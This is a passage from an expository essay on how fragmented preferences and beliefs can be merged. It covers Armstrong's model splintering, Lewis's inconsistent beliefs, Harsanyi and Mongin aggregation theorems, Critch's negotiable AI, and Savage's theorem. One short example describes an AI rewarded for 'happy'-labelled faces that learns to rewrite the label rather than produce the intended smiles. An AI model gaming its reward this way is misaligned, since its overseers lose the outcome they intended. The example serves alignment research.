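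Armstrong's second method treats each preference as a request for a certain distance between two outcomes. If H is preferred to G with weight w, the utility of H should exceed that of G by w. Since the requests may conflict, the method picks the utilities that minimise the total squared error:

Σ (w − (U(H) − U(G)))²

If we fix B at 0, the two methods give the following results.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
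|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding normalised utilities | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| Minimising squared error | ⅔ | 0 | −⅔ | −1 | −1 |

A is now above B, and a preference for B over F would not change that. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 that the two short comparisons together imply and the 1 that the direct comparison implies.

The method works less well when the partial models have nothing in common. Suppose a person prefers A to C, both outcomes at work, and B to D, both outcomes at home, and has no other preferences. The formula sets the difference in utility within each pair but doesn't determine how the pairs compare. Armstrong gives both pairs the same average utility, which makes A and B equally good. None of the person's preferences support this ranking, because the person has never thought about work and home in the same model.

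Partial preferences can also form a loop, as the reports about the three lamps did. If one model favours A over B, another B over C, and a third C over A, no two of these preferences conflict, but no utility function satisfies all three. With equal weights, minimising the squared error makes A, B and C equally good, which is consistent but contradicts all three preferences.

### When a concept splits

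Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when a partial model is applied to a world it does not fit. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he told Filan that it occurs when the features on which someone built their goals break down. The term covers cases from a complete change of ontology to a car in an unfamiliar colour. Armstrong calls the attempt to carry a goal across such a break "concept extrapolation".

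Sometimes an old concept has only one plausible successor. The meaning of "energy" changed when physicists adopted relativity, but there was little doubt about what should replace the old concept. Temperature, however, has at least two successors: the physicist's concept, which is the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and how hot or cold something feels. Someone who cared about temperature before the two were distinguished must now decide which one they cared about.

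In Armstrong's simplest AI example, a system is rewarded for images of faces labelled happy. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". The system then learns to change the text. The smile and the word always went together in the old data, so the reward could have been for either. Now they can differ, and the old reward does not determine which one the system should pursue. The two readings of "the right end" of the corridor differ in the same way.

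Armstrong's model splintering formalism makes the idea exact. A model consists of features, a set of environments that those features describe, and a probability distribution over them. A better model comes with a map q from some of its environments back to the old ones. A new reward function R* carries over an old one, R, if it gives each new environment e* the reward of the old environment it corresponds to:

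R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

The equation fixes the reward only where q applies. Elsewhere the agent needs a simple or natural extension of R, and the reward splinters if there is no such extension or more than one. Armstrong does not define "natural", so an ontological crisis is easier to detect with his formalism than to resolve.

Armstrong proposes that the system notice the break, produce several candidate goals, and choose between them using further information such as human feedback. The number of candidates depends on the data. He describes a classification task in which each image has two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of every digit would also be enough to classify the images. If the system then sees images with a zero above a one, it should distinguish between top and bottom,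 but if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should distinguish between the halves instead.

Two people who share a world model and a utility function can adopt the same better model and end up with different terminal values. Suppose that floods, blight and feuds always came in the same years during a villager's lifetime. The villager could use the concept of a "bad year" without deciding which of the three mattered. If a dam then stops the floods but not the feuds, the villager has to decide, and a neighbour might decide differently.

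Armstrong thinks extrapolation can go well. His example is votes for women, which he sees as a fairly direct extension of the statement that "all men are created equal", though its writers did not intend it. He also says no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and he considers the question mostly experimental. His example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who judge the extrapolation a success hold the values it produced.

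### Several maps in one mind

If values belong to partial models, one person must be able to hold several models at once. David Lewis wrote in *Logic for equivocators* (1982) that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot.

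Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs would act. On Nassau Street, asked which way is north, Lewis points at a right angle to the street. On the train, he points along the track. To get between the street and the track, he walks at right angles to both. Each of these acts makes sense given some of his beliefs, but no single consistent map explains them all. A theorist who insists on one map must choose which behaviour to explain by belief and treat the rest as something else, although all of it looks equally deliberate.

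Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed that beliefs come in fragments, each consistent in itself. A person who never uses two fragments together may never notice that they conflict.

Fragments also help explain cases that involve no contradiction. Egan describes someone who is watching a film when the power fails and goes upstairs to check their email on a computer that needs the same power. They know how electricity works but don't apply that knowledge until a moment later, when they slap their forehead. Allowing a single set of beliefs to be inconsistent would not explain this, because the set either contains a belief or doesn't, whatever the situation.

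Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare the mind to a phone book. A phone book sorted by name is nearly useless to someone who has a number and wants to know whose it is, even though it contains the answer. They propose describing a person with an "access table", which lists situations and the information the person can use in each. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they put a credence function in each row. In one of their examples, someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" may still be stuck on a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in "mt". That person's table has one row for when "dreamt" is on their mind and another for when it isn't.

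An access table summarises behaviour, not the brain's machinery. It has to be fairly short, because a table with a row for every situation would list what the person does without explaining it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than some rival accounts of such failures but calls it a crude simplification.

### One set of desires or several

Elga and Rayo's rule for rational choice is that a person in situation c should maximise expected utility using the credences in row c:

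EU_c(A) = Σ P_c(o | A) × U(o)

This is the usual formula, except that P has a subscript for the situation and U does not, so the agent has many pictures of the world but one set of values. Stalnaker had made much the same point in 1984. He said that a person's actions may all be rational if each aims at something the person wants and follows some coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all.

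Fragmented beliefs therefore don't imply fragmented terminal values. Instrumental values do fragment, because each is computed from whichever credences are in use. To go north, Lewis would want to walk along the track when he is on the train and at a right angle to the street when he is on Nassau Street, though his destination might be the same. If he combines his beliefs and corrects the map, the instrumental conflict disappears and he gives up nothing he cared about. Elga and Rayo think that rationality often requires ordinary people to follow trains of thought like this, which make their minds more unified.

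But the formalism allows U to have a subscript too. In a footnote, Elga and Rayo let each row contain both a credence function and a value function, so that a person's values could change with the situation along with their beliefs. Choices alone may not show which version is correct. Suppose that a dam operator always opens the gates when deciding from the office and always keeps them shut when deciding on the dam wall. Opening them has a value of −20, as before. The operator might have one set of values, with a flood at −100, and a credence in a flood of 0.9 in the office and 0.1 on the wall. Or the operator might have a credence of 0.5 in both places but value a flood at −100 in the office and −30 on the wall. Keeping the gates shut would then be worth −50 in the office and −15 on the wall, so the operator would give the same orders.

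The legal scholar Dan Kahan describes people whose beliefs and values seem to change together. In an essay for the Cultural Cognition Project, he imagines an astrophysicist who assumes at work that everything in the universe, including human behaviour, follows from earlier states and the laws of nature. At home, she believes that people freely choose their actions. She is proud of her children's hard work and outraged when a friend's husband is unfaithful. Kahan calls this cognitive dualism and considers it entirely rational. In his view, each belief exists only as part of a cluster of emotions, moral judgments and desires that lets her do certain things, so she contradicts herself only if those things conflict, and studying black holes does not conflict with being a good mother.

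Kahan's astrophysicist is fictional, but his other case comes from interview studies. Some doctors and scientists, and students training for those careers, use the theory of evolution at work and reject it in their religious lives. When interviewers asked them about the contradiction, they stared blankly, shrugged, or explained that the evolution they rejected at home and the evolution they used at work were "entirely different things". Kahan also cites research in which religious students who did not believe in evolution learned it as readily as those who did.

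The astrophysicist's pride presupposes that her children are responsible for what they do, but the physics she uses at work has no concept of responsibility. To merge the two models, she would first have to decide what counts as a person's own effort in a world of particles. That would be a small ontological crisis, and she avoids it in the way Dai describes, by leaving the everyday model alone. Many philosophers would add that a good translation between her models exists, so both could be true. But if the doctor's two beliefs concern the same question, such as whether humans descend from earlier animals, one of them is false, however useful each may be.

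Kahan's defence also depends on the two beliefs about evolution applying to different decisions. A doctor can keep them apart while one guides prescriptions and the other guides worship, but both would apply if a religious community asked the doctor whether to teach evolution at its school. The interviews show that some people live comfortably with such beliefs, but not what happens when both beliefs apply to one decision. People's descriptions of their own beliefs are also weak evidence about which beliefs guide them.

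### Subagents and shared world models

Writers on AI alignment have two pictures of a divided mind that differ on this point. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* and other essays by Kaj Sotala describe a mind as a collection of subagents that have different goals, may have their own beliefs, and form no simple hierarchy. Sotala also allows for a more passive reading, on which the "parts" are sets of beliefs that one system uses one at a time, which makes them very close to Egan's fragments. The active reading has to explain how the mind ever behaves coherently, since many ways of combining several agents' preferences don't produce a consistent ranking.

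*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, written at the AI safety research programme MATS, focuses on how preferences compete. Most preferences are dormant until something makes them salient. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family. His veganism affects his shopping every day, while his wish for family harmony matters mainly when he visits home. The two rarely conflict, but they do when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Bob feels guilty about whichever preference loses, and he may compensate by giving to an animal charity or by being especially kind to his parents. Or he may decide that his family are disappointing people anyway, a change of belief that weakens the losing preference. This is only an illustration, but it includes a link from values to beliefs that an access table leaves out.

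*The self-unalignment problem* offers a toy model that divides a person differently. The person has parts with different goals, one world model that all the parts share, and a mechanism that turns the parts' wishes into actions. Every part therefore learns a new fact at the same time. If Bob learned that the "chicken" was made of soya, his vegan side and his family side would both be satisfied. If the chicken is real, more information won't help him, because the parts already agree on the facts and conflict only in their values.

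A shared world model can describe Bob at the dinner table, where both preferences are active and he knows what is on the plate. It can't describe Lewis on the train or the person who goes upstairs to a dead computer, because in those cases one part of the mind doesn't know something that another part knows. Separate models can describe these cases, and they predict that some inner conflicts will end as soon as the parts exchange information. A person could have both kinds of conflict, so there may be no general answer to whether the parts of a mind share a world model.

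Unifying a divided mind only requires combining its parts' goals if the parts share a world model, but if they have separate models, the quality of a part's beliefs can determine how much its goals count. *The self-unalignment problem* warns that some parts' values could be lost because those parts had worse world models. If each part has limited computing power, a part with simple goals can use most of it to predict the world, while a part with complicated goals must use much of it to work out what it wants. The simple goals would then tend to win, even if the person cared more about the complicated ones.

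## Merging agents who differ in both beliefs and values

A government, a company board or a family often has to act as one agent on behalf of members who disagree about both the facts and what matters. Economists have long asked whether a single set of credences and a single utility function can represent all the members. They usually test this with the Pareto condition, which requires the merged agent to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. This seemingly weak condition almost completely determines the form of the merged agent's values when the members share their beliefs. If they share neither beliefs nor values, it usually forces the merged agent to ignore all but one of them.

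### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the positive result in 1955. He assumed that each party maximises expected utility, that the merged agent does too, and that the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the parties are. It follows that the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

U(o) = a₁U₁(o) + … + aₙUₙ(o) + b

If the merged agent must also respect every unanimous preference, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

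Each option can be described by the list of expected utilities that the parties give it. If two options have the same list, every party is indifferent between them, so the merged agent must be too. Its expected utility therefore depends only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two options, the expected utility for each party, and for the merged agent, is the average of its utilities for the two. The only functions of the list that preserve all such averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

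For example, two dam operators both put the probability of a flood at 0.9, but only the second wants to protect the spawning ground downstream. Keeping the gates shut is worth −90 to each operator. Opening them is worth −20 to the first and −95 to the second. With equal weights, the totals are −180 for shut gates and −115 for open ones, so the merged agent opens them. It would keep them shut only if the second operator's weight were more than fourteen times the first's. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they mean little unless the operators' utilities are on a common scale.

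Harsanyi's parties choose between lotteries with known odds, so they cannot disagree about how likely an outcome is. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) consider this too restrictive, because much political disagreement is about how to reach shared goals such as peace and prosperity.

### What breaks when beliefs differ

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published the first impossibility result in 1979, which applies to groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved a version in which each party, and the merged agent, maximises expected utility using its own credences. According to Brandl's summary in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Mongin concluded that if the merged agent satisfies the Pareto condition, its preferences must be identical to those of one party,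 unless all the parties have the same beliefs or all have the same utility function.

Two dam operators who disagree only about whether the river will flood can merge by averaging their credences, and two who disagree only about how much the spawning ground matters can merge by adding their utilities. Merging becomes difficult when one operator expects a flood and cares only about the farmers, while the other expects a dry spring and also cares about the fish.

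Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives a short proof based on a bet. It assumes that each party cares about something that none of the others care about. Suppose an operator with a credence of 0.9 in a flood has a garden that nobody else cares about. A bet would improve the garden by 1 unit if there is a flood and damage it by 2 units if there isn't. The operator expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 units and wants the bet. Everyone else is indifferent, so the Pareto condition requires the merged agent to consider the bet at least as good as no bet. But if the merged agent's credence in a flood is 0.5 and it gives the operator any weight, it expects the garden to lose 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units, so it refuses.

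By varying the stakes, we can construct such a conflict for any merged credence other than 0.9. A second operator with a credence of 0.1 and their own private interest would likewise require a merged credence of 0.1. The merged agent can't have both credences, so it must give one operator zero weight. The assumption about private interests is also weaker than it sounds. As Nakamura notes, it is equivalent to the parties' utility functions being linearly independent, which means roughly that no one's values are a combination of the others'.

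### A duel that both men want

Many economists have concluded from the theorem that the Pareto condition is too strong, rather than that disagreement makes fair compromise impossible. Gilboa and colleagues use the example of a duel to explain why. Two gentlemen may fight at dawn or back down. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0.

| | First man wins | Second man wins | No duel |
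|---|---|---|---|
| First man's utility | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Second man's utility | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Each man is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so he expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel and prefers it to backing down. The Pareto condition requires the merged agent to prefer the duel as well. But the men's utilities sum to −4 whoever wins, so a merged agent that weights them equally would call off the duel whatever it believed about their marksmanship.

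Weighting the two men's interests unequally hardly helps. Even if the merged agent accepted the first man's belief that he will probably win, it would favour the duel only if it gave his interests more than 41 times the weight of his opponent's. No shared belief would make both men want to fight, since each needs a probability of winning above five sixths; they agree only because their opposite beliefs about who will win offset their opposite interests.

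Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement in which the parties share a preference but not the reasons for it (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997). An obituary of him, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to act, even if everyone is rational and shares it. For example, all the members of a society may want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. An observer who wants to respect their judgment must therefore look at the probabilities and utilities behind it, and in a case of spurious unanimity the members disagree about both. Mongin does not extend this conclusion to voting, because a unanimous vote is a decision and may have democratic authority even if the voters had conflicting reasons.

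The two men's unanimity is spurious, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to endorse the duel. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the duel is wrong, because the men might have a right to fight.

### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues propose a Pareto condition restricted to options whose outcomes depend only on events to which all the parties assign the same probability. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the merged agent must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the merged agent's utility function is a linear combination of the parties' utility functions and its credences are a linear combination of their credences, as in linear pooling.

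Surprisingly, the condition determines the merged beliefs even though it applies only where nobody disagrees about probabilities. The proof starts with an event to which every party gives probability one half. Suppose the merged agent gives it a higher probability and prefers prize x to prize y. It then prefers "x if the event happens, y if not" to the reverse. But every party is indifferent between the two, so the merged agent violates the condition. It must therefore give the event probability one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that any event can be divided into smaller ones of any probability, which lets them extend the argument to show that the merged probability of every event is a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities, with the same weights for every event.

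The restricted condition does not apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. If the merged agent gives both men equal weight, it puts each man's chance of winning at one half. At those odds each man would expect −2, so the merged agent stops the fight.

The theorem allows different weights for beliefs and for values. A merged agent could rely mostly on the engineer for facts about the river and mostly on the villagers for what matters. But the theorem also allows it to put all the weight on one party, or to make some weights negative, and ruling these out requires further conditions. The result of this kind of averaging also depends on whether pooling happens before or after learning. Dietrich later proved a similar theorem for weighted geometric averages, which avoid this problem.

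*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) identifies another drawback. Suppose a pump has stopped because of a blocked inlet, a blown fuse or a broken shaft, each equally likely. One engineer has checked the fuse and the other has checked the shaft, and both parts were fine. Each engineer now gives a blocked inlet a probability of one half, so the restricted condition requires the merged agent to be indifferent between betting for and against one. But if the engineers compared notes, they would know that the inlet is blocked. Someone who knows the parties' beliefs well enough to apply the condition would also know enough to combine this information.

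Brandl's method also determines the weights. It rescales each party's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, adds the rescaled utilities, and takes a simple average of the parties' credences. In the duel, losing becomes 0, winning 1 and no duel 5/6. Having no duel then scores 5/3 across the two parties and fighting scores 1, so the merged agent again stops the duel.

Brandl proved that, with three or more parties, this is the only method that satisfies six conditions. One of them, anonymity, requires the method to treat all parties alike. This is a drawback because the hydrologist's credence in a flood counts no more than anyone else's. Without anonymity, the other five conditions still allow fixed weights that differ between parties and between beliefs and values. Another drawback is that the rescaling gives the same range, from 0 to 1, to someone who risks their life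 and someone who risks a wet lawn, provided that these are the extremes of what each cares about.

In Brandl's method, someone who is indifferent to every outcome also has no influence on the merged beliefs. The method infers beliefs from preferences, and total indifference is compatible with any belief. This couples beliefs and values in a peculiar way, since a person's beliefs count only if they care about something.

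### Ranges of belief and reserved judgment

So far, each party has had one exact credence for each claim. Real people are often less definite, and we might hope that vaguer beliefs would be easier to merge. In one common model, a party has a set of probability distributions, called priors, that it considers plausible. It considers one option at least as good as another only if every prior supports that judgment, and otherwise it may reserve judgment.

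Using sets of priors helps if the parties' sets overlap. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe a 2016 theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, every prior in the merged agent's set must be plausible to every party to whom the agent gives positive weight. For example, if one operator puts the probability of a flood between 0.4 and 0.7 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9, the merged agent can represent both by using values from 0.6 to 0.7. If the ranges don't overlap, the agent must give at least one operator no weight.

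Nakamura shows that even this solution can fail in a model where parties may consider some of their priors more plausible than others. The merged agent must ignore at least one party unless all the parties agree on at least one prior as most plausible. If two operators differ only in that one considers 0.70 the most likely value and the other 0.69, the merged agent can represent only one of them.

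Kurata and Nakamura also consider a second version of the Pareto condition for cases where people reserve judgment, which says that if no party considers X at least as good as Y, the merged agent must not do so either. This condition can produce spurious unanimity even between people with exactly the same beliefs, although it seems reasonable because doubts are also information.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other state the reverse. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state. The reform has an expected value of 10 for Ann at 0.8 and for Bob at 0.2, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Under the second version, the merged agent can't say so either. But their utilities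 from the reform add up to −40 in either state, so a merged agent that gives them equal weight would prefer the status quo whatever its beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura proved that, when the parties' utility functions are linearly independent, the second version lets the merged agent give weight only to the values of one party or of parties who share one exact prior.

They avoid this result by applying the condition only where the parties' values agree on the relevant outcomes. For every selection of one prior from each party, the merged agent must then keep at least one weighted average of the selected priors. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann puts the probability of the first state between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. A merged agent that used only 0.8 would approve the reform, although neither politician considers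 it at least as good as the status quo. A single value between 0.3 and 0.6 would meet the requirement. But if all parties have the same range, the merged agent must keep the whole range, so it cannot be more decisive than they are. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) gives a complementary rule, under which the merged agent's set contains only weighted averages of the parties' priors and so adds no uncertainty beyond their disagreement.

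People can be unsure of their values as well as their beliefs. The villager deciding whether "bad years" mattered because of floods or because of feuds might find several utility functions acceptable. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study parties who have this kind of uncertainty but agree about probabilities. If the merged agent respects reserved judgments, then for every way of picking one acceptable utility function from each party, it must keep some weighted sum of those functions, so it can't settle the villager's uncertainty by dropping the less convenient meaning. The result requires at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their acceptable utility functions.

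### Shifting weight to the better predictor

Another approach is to accept bets like the ones in the impossibility proof. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries, that might build one AI system to act for both. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about what the system will observe. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change its mind. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, which is a plan covering every possible observation. Any change to the plan that helps one party would hurt the other.

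The parties judge each policy before the system starts, each by its own beliefs and values. If the system can also choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂ for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Each party's expected utility is itself a sum over possible observations, in which the party weights each observation by the probability it gave it. The system can plan its response to each observation separately. After observing o, it should therefore choose the act A that maximises

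w₁P₁(o) × EU₁(A | o) + w₂P₂(o) × EU₂(A | o)

EU₁(A | o) is the expected utility of A according to the first party's own values and its beliefs after updating on o. The system multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened, and never averages the parties' beliefs.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to sum to 1.

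| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First party's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second party's probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| New weights (first to second) | 3 to 1 | 1 to 7 |

Before the observation, each party prefers this policy to one that keeps the weights at one half. The first party expects its weight after the observation to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69, based on its own probabilities. The second party expects the same for itself, although they can't both be right.

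Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what the parties would lose by keeping the weights fixed. Alice and Bob will share a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever was right, but only 20 from a robot that always splits it. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27, even though neither cares about the colour. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would agree on the probability of every observation, the ratio of their weights would never change, and the result would be Harsanyi's theorem.

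The formula is the same as for a Bayesian mixture of two models, except that each model comes with a utility function. Critch describes the system as if it were unsure about a fictitious fact, namely whether the first party has both the true model and the right goals or the second party does. The system therefore treats evidence about the weather as if it were evidence about what is worth pursuing. This link comes from the parties' agreement, since neither party makes it alone. The system avoids Mongin's impossibility result because the value it gives an outcome depends on the fictitious fact. This makes its utility state-dependent, which his theorem does not allow.

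The values of whoever predicts better tend to dominate, whether or not those values are wiser or more widely shared. After four observations like the rain, the ratio would be 81 to 1. Which party gains influence also depends on what the system observes. If it measures only water levels, a villager who understands the valley's feuds gains no influence from that knowledge, while the engineer's goals gain weight every spring. A party that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its influence.

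The parties may come to regret the agreement but must be willing to uphold it after the bets have been settled, as Critch and Russell note. Critch lists further problems. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should learn from him instead of betting against him. Parties may also lie about their beliefs or goals to gain influence. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can also be Pareto-optimal.

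Critch's method also favours the duel, since at equal weights fighting is worth 0.10 + 0.10 and backing down is worth 0. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would reject both this agreement and the one about the cake. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but think that trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. They therefore count one option as better than another only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. Their aim is to identify agreements that make people better off, which a duel between two overconfident men probably doesn't do. Critch wants to know what rivals would sign, because without an agreement they might build competing machines.

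### Coalitions instead of mergers

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubts that agents should merge into a single utility maximiser. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are each proportional to the amount of cake they get. If the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or doesn't care who gets it. The sum leaves out any value they place on fairness between them. They also have reasons to lie about their utilities, and whoever ends up without cake has a reason to break the agreement.

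Ngo proposes coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of subagents that keep their own goals and bargain over how to make decisions. The subagents would prefer procedures that reward honesty, like the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. In his sketch, subagents settle predictions through a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He uses voting for values because subagents can eventually observe which predictions were correct, but not which values are.

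In *Coalitional agency*, an earlier essay, Ngo connects the idea to ontological crises. A believer who learns that there are no souls could drop the goal of reaching heaven or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Ngo expects such goals to be hard to remove and the outcome to depend on their bargaining power. Even "dumb" subagents could keep their influence as others become more intelligent, because they secured it earlier.

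This seems opposite to Critch's result, in which poor predictors lose influence. But Ngo cites Critch in support, because subagents who bet their influence on what will happen resemble traders in a prediction market. The two ideas are compatible only if some influence is protected from the bets, because otherwise a subagent with a bad world model would lose its vote on values too.

One reader objected that two merging agents would want a Pareto-optimal outcome. If a bargaining procedure gave them any other outcome, both could gain by choosing a different merger. The Pareto-optimal mergers are those that maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities, sometimes after a coin toss. Another reader pointed out that if Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, she should welcome a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake and a 50% chance of none.

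The first objection is mathematically correct, with one qualification. If the parties have different beliefs, the merged agent on the frontier is Critch's system with its shifting weights, not one that maximises a fixed sum of the parties' utilities using one shared set of beliefs. Ngo's reply is about what the parties can actually build. A married couple could avoid the waste of uncoordinated decisions by making one spouse a dictator who took full account of the other's wishes. But few people would trust a spouse with that power, so couples accept some waste and each keep some control. Another reader suggested that two AI systems could solve the trust problem by jointly supervising how their successor is built. Ngo answered that this would work only if their goals were written explicitly in their code, which isn't the case for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

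A merger on the frontier therefore does better if the parties can verify each other's goals and enforce the agreement. Otherwise, a coalition may do better. Ngo admits that his theory is vague and speculative, and he has no theorem showing that bargaining would lead to the procedures he describes.

### From several people to one mind

The theorems treat each party as a complete agent, with its own credences and utility function, but the parts of one mind may be much simpler. The impossibility result applies to these parts only if they differ in both credences and utility functions, which Elga and Rayo allow in a footnote. In the main version of their access table, a person has different credences in different situations but only one utility function. This is one of Mongin's exceptions, and any average of the credences satisfies the Pareto condition. In *The self-unalignment problem*, the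 parts have different goals but share a world model, which is Harsanyi's case.

Even then, it is less clear why the merged mind should satisfy the Pareto condition. We respect agreement between people partly because we think each person has a right to be heard, and a passing mood may have no such right. Suppose someone is offered a job abroad. At the office they long for quiet and imagine the job would be quiet, while at home they long for adventure and imagine it would be exciting. They want to accept in both moods, but the agreement is spurious, and a friend would advise them to find out what the job is like.

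Critch's theorem applies only to parties who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Nations may do so, but two parts of a mind with the same memories have less reason to disagree. Pooling their information could end the disagreement before they had anything to bet on. Some parts may never compare their beliefs, as with Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't know each other's beliefs.

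Critch nevertheless suggests that something similar may happen in people. Many people feel that they can answer moral questions by observing the world. If a person's mind contains several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and goals, and gives more weight to whichever predicts best, this shift in weight might feel like discovering a moral truth. Critch offers this as an interpretation, not a psychological finding. If it is right, a person could change their values because of evidence that has no bearing on those values, such as a correct forecast by someone whose politics they had doubted.

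*Hierarchical Agency* argues that we still lack a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. A good theory would describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, whereas a theory of voting starts with agents and produces a contract rather than another agent. Ngo's proposal has a similar gap because it assumes that subagents understand their situation well enough to protect their interests, which he finds plausible for broad worldviews but less so for smaller parts. For example, a part of the mind that only guides a hand to a cup acts for about a second and has no long-term plans to bargain over.

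## Telling beliefs and values apart

The theorems on merging take each party's credences and utilities as given, but we can only infer these from what people say and do. The same choices may fit either a difference in credences or a difference in utilities, as with the dam operator who gives one order in the office and another on the wall. Anyone planning a merger needs to know which difference explains the choices.

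### Savage's separation

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed how choices might reveal both. Savage treated an act as a list that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. A bet on a flood, for example, pays a prize in the states with a flood and nothing in the others. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among all such acts meet certain conditions, there is a probability p and a utility function u such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

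Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) × u(g(s))

The sums run over all states s. Only one p works, and suitable utility functions differ only in scale and zero point. We therefore seem able to use an agent's choices to separate its beliefs from its values completely.

The method works by comparing bets. Suppose an operator would rather win £10 if the river floods than win £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to them in both cases, this preference shows that they consider a flood more likely than not. But someone with a house by the river may need money more after a flood, and so prefer to win it then even while thinking a flood unlikely, which is the same reason people buy insurance.

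The table gives two descriptions of such a homeowner.

| | Credences (dry, flood) | Utility of the prize (dry, flood) | Credence × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Description 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 6.25, 25 | 5, 5 |

In the first description, the homeowner thinks the river is as likely to flood as not and values the prize equally in both states. In the second, the homeowner expects a dry spring but values the prize four times as much after a flood. If we rescale the utilities of all other outcomes in the same way, multiplying them by 0.625 in the dry state and by 2.5 in a flood, every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so no bet could show which is right.

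The same trick works for any number of states. We can replace the probability p with another probability q if we also replace u with a state-dependent utility, one that varies with the state:

v_s(x) = (p(s) / q(s)) × u(x)

Baccelli (2021) draws out the consequences in *Expected Utility in 3D*. We could describe all agents who meet Savage's conditions as having the same credences and attribute any differences in their behavior to their utilities. We couldn't even tell which states an agent rules out, because someone who gives a flood zero probability makes the same choices as someone who expects a flood but thinks nothing would matter after it.

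Baccelli also notices that in any state the agent doesn't rule out, the rescaling preserves the agent's ranking of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Choices therefore largely reveal what the agent wants in each state, but they leave its beliefs almost entirely open. They also don't reveal how much a prize in one state is worth compared with the same prize in another.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help either. When evidence rules out some states, the products in the last column don't change for the rest, so both descriptions still predict the same choices. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if a person's beliefs really are probabilities, we can't test whether they are the ones that Savage's method assigns. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two systems of axioms that allow utility to depend on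 the state, and one of them does yield a unique probability. The other doesn't because it relies on an auxiliary probability that someone has to choose arbitrarily.

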